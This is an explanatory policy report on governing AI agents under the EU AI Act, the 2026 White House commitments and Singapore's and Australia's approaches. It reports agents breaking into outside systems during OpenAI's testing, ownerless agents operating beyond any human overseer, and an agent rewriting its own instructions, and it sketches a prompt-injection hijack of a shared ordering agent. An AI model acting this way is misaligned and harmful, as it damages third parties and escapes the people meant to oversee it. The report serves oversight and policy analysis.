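The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act covers agents under its existing definitions rather than as a separate category. It calls this thinking preliminary.

A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list covering eight sensitive areas, including employment, credit and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites an early estimate that the Act would impose no obligations on 85% of AI systems.

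Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. A simple program that ranks job applicants probably is high-risk, while an agent that spends a week booking travel without supervision probably is not. Greater autonomy does not make a system high-risk, but a high-risk system needs stronger oversight the more autonomous it is.

Microsoft's network agents are a borderline case. The list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows the meaning of "safety component". A system that only automates work or makes a service more efficient does not perform a safety function, though it can still qualify if its failure would endanger people or property. An agent that diagnoses a faulty switch may therefore fall outside the law, while one that can shut down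 a hospital's connection falls within it.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their providers may not know how customers will use them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that an agent sold as suitable for almost anything should count as high-risk unless its provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent choosing between job applicants. The guidelines are not binding, but this is a good rule because it stops a provider from profiting from a use while disclaiming it.

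Companies cannot avoid the duties by putting a person in the loop. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk. Dividing the work among several small agents does not seem to avoid the duties either. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that the Commission would assess agentic systems as a whole.

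### The delay to December 2027

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems with listed sensitive uses. The July amendments postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed it because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

Older systems are largely exempt. A company that starts selling a recruitment agent in November 2027 could still sell the same type in 2030 without complying, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid changing the design, although few agents stay unchanged for long. Companies and regulators will probably disagree about whether replacing an agent's language model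 is a significant change.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. An agent like OpenClaw, which rewrites its own instructions, could have this problem. With a tamper-evident record of every change to the instructions, the provider could at least find out when the agent started to behave differently. The paper advises providers to begin by listing everything the agent can do to the outside world, the data and systems it uses, and the people it affects.

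### Three deployments

| Deployment | Provider | Deployer | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employer's recruitment agent | The vendor, or sometimes the employer | The employer | Yes, from December 2027, unless an older system is exempt |
| OpenClaw running private errands on a laptop | The project's developers, though they may be exempt | Nobody | Probably not |
| An agent with no owner | Its developer, if anyone can find them | Possibly nobody | Only if its work is high-risk |

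If an employer buys a product made for recruitment, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. If the employer instead takes a general-purpose agent that was not high-risk and uses it to screen job applications, the employer becomes the provider. Somebody is legally responsible in both cases, but they may be unable to carry out their duties. For example, a shop with twenty staff would have to answer for a system built on a model it can't inspect.

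The Act's definition of a deployer, which Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* reproduces, excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity". Someone who books a holiday with the OpenClaw agent on her laptop therefore has no duty to oversee it. If she uses the same agent the next day to choose a new employee for her shop, she is acting professionally and may have the duties of both deployer and provider, though a regulator would have little chance of noticing.

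The developers of OpenClaw could count as providers even though they give the software away. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts most open-source systems, but not high-risk ones. Under the draft guidelines, an open-source agent that people can use for anything might lose the exemption unless its developers clearly rule out high-risk uses. This rule is much harder to defend for volunteers than for a company, because volunteers can't monitor or correct copies on other people's computers. Article 14 would also add little for the machine's owner, since she can already turn it off.

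Trading is not on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would probably not cover an ownerless agent that trades for fifty investors, even if its builder were known. Assessing people's creditworthiness is on the list, so anyone who launched an agent to do that in the EU without a way to stop it would break the law. In effect, Article 14 prohibits sovereign agents from doing high-risk work.

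That prohibition works only against a developer whom the authorities can identify. An agent created by another agent has no obvious provider under the law. Such an agent may also have no deployer, because the people who rent out computers to it or hold its tokens don't direct it. Authorities would have to rely on orders to hosts and payment companies, which could restrict the agent but wouldn't supply the human overseer that the Act requires.

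### What the EU could do about OpenAI

Article 14 would not have prevented OpenAI's agent break-ins of 2026, which involved models in training and testing. Under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must manage that risk, including the risk from a model's ability to act autonomously. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

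The July amendments also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act. The Office supervises most agents whose provider also makes the underlying model, such as ChatGPT Agent. It can demand access to the system, order the provider to preserve records, inspect its premises and appoint outside experts. METR's researchers, by contrast, could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

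A company that refuses to cooperate can face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day. The penalty continues until the company complies, and the office can also impose other fines, though a rich company might prefer to pay for a week or two rather than reveal something embarrassing. The office cannot use these powers to enforce Article 14 until the rules for high-risk systems take effect.

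### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

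The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report, sets out its four recommendations. Each company should:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- hire an external auditor or evaluator to check them independently;
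- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports.

The first recommendation covers training, which Article 14 does not. The board committee might also have helped OpenAI. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that the company ignored employees' security concerns months before the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor could have taken those concerns to directors who were not responsible for the release schedule.

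But the company does not have to share the auditor's findings with anyone outside it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that the agreement provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. He is a critic of the agreement, but news coverage supports him. Reuters describes reports going only to the board, and Duball found no announced means of enforcing the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding".

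The company also chooses and presumably pays its auditor, who may not want to lose a client. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under public rules and regulators can punish them. The recommendations don't include warning victims either, so a company could have followed all four and still left Australia's government waiting for a warning.

The document suggests that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Trump also mentioned a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry. According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, which would help define how companies report incidents.

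Existing law may provide some accountability sooner. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a California class action accuse OpenAI of breaking the state's computer-fraud law in the attack on Hugging Face and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the court agrees, companies will have a financial reason to supervise agents even without a law like Article 14. But victims can sue only after the damage is done, and only if they know whom to sue.

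### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's approach falls between the EU's law and the American promises. In January 2026 its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework is voluntary, like the White House document, but a public body wrote it and it deals specifically with agents. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before use, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, tell users what it can do, and train them to use it responsibly.

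For someone setting up an agent, this is more practical than Article 14, which leaves most of the details to the provider. Its weakness is that a careless company can ignore it. Customers and insurers could make it more effective by doing business only with companies that follow it.

Australia's experience supports a legal duty to report. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. Görgen adds that, days later, OpenAI published its own reporting rules with a list of incidents that omitted the breach. By November the Australian government was planning tougher AI rules, according to Information Age.

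A notification deadline would have shortened the delay but not ended it. The EU's data protection law gives companies 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data. If OpenAI had faced the same deadline for telling victims about break-ins by its agents, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 57 days after the breach instead of 83. Of those 57 days, 54 passed before OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, so a deadline would have to come with a duty to monitor. Australia would also need a way to enforce its rules against a company in California, perhaps by making compliance a condition of selling services to Australian customers.

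The EU AI Act only partly solves this problem. Article 26 requires a deployer that discovers a serious incident to tell the provider and the authorities immediately, but it does not require the deployer to warn an outside organisation whose computers the agent has entered.

### What companies will build without being told to

A law can require a stop button or a log, but somebody still has to build the agent infrastructure that supports it. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, led the earlier paper on agent infrastructure. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, he divides such infrastructure by purpose and asks who has a reason to pay for it.

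Companies have strong reasons to help users control their agents, because people are more likely to buy an agent they can control. Chan expects companies to offer limited permissions, previews of an agent's actions, and ways to undo them. Chan also expects them to build tools that help agents deal with websites and with one another, because an agent that every website blocks is useless. Robinhood's spending limits, Cloudflare's payment tools and the Agent Name Service fit this prediction.

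The incentive to prevent failures is weaker when they spread across many companies. Suppose fifty shops use the same agent to order stock, and hidden text on one supplier's website hijacks the agent at all fifty. Each shop sees one strange order, and only someone who can compare the shops' records will recognise an attack. Chan suggests pooling anonymised records from different companies, along with circuit breakers for emergencies. No shop would choose an agent for its contribution to such a system, and competing agent makers would be reluctant to share data.

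Financial history suggests that governments often step in only after a disaster. After the 1987 crash, American regulators standardised circuit breakers for stock markets, and after the 2008 crisis, Congress created a council to watch for risks across the financial system.

Chan finds that only one gap, access to official identity checks, clearly needs government action now. For example, a business may want its agent to prove to a supplier that the agent represents a registered company. Private firms can write the software, but the government has to publish the key that lets the supplier check an official ID. For other possible problems, such as poor security, hidden favouritism and systems that don't work together, Chan recommends that governments monitor the market and intervene if evidence of harm appears.

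Chan's argument for restraint is reasonable when a bad product harms its customers, who can complain or leave, but it is less convincing when the product harms outsiders. Hugging Face was not a customer of OpenAI's test agents, so it could not have used customer pressure to make them safer. He also acknowledges that companies do not always respond rationally to incentives.

### Public identity checks and surveillance

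Chan warns that monitoring systems might enable government surveillance, and that people might refuse to use government-built tools because they fear being watched or censored. Technical choices largely determine how serious the danger is, as the identity check shows.

Suppose the traveller's agent shows official ID to twenty businesses a day. If each business asks a government server whether the ID is valid, the server can record 7,300 of her dealings a year, including visits to a clinic's website or payments to a political party. If the government instead publishes its key, each business can check the ID's signature on its own computer without revealing the dealing to the government.

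The private method makes revocation slower, because each business would rely on a downloaded list of cancelled IDs that might be a day old. That delay seems acceptable for hotel bookings. For a large bank transfer, a live check might be worth the loss of privacy, particularly if a body other than the government ran the server.

The traveller may not want the businesses to know who she is either. A zero-knowledge proof could show, without revealing her name, that the agent acts for a real, registered person. But if the agent did harm, complete anonymity would prevent a victim from finding her. One solution would be to encrypt her name so that two independent bodies, such as a court and a privacy regulator, must both agree to reveal it. They could still collude, but neither could identify critics of the government on its own.

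Shared monitoring poses a greater risk because it needs continuous information about what agents do. To spot an attack on the fifty shops, a monitor might need only the hourly number of unusual orders, not customers' names or purchases. Even anonymous records can identify people if they are detailed enough. A government could start with simple counts and require a court order for anything more, though officials would be tempted to ask for wider access after every serious incident.

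The danger would remain if companies ran the infrastructure. A payment company or internet gateway can also watch its customers, and a government can order it to hand over the data it collects. Almeida and colleagues favour spreading authority over agents among several independent bodies. A government could do this by publishing its identity keys, letting others run the checks and having a separate agency, with no power to investigate individuals, monitor pooled records.
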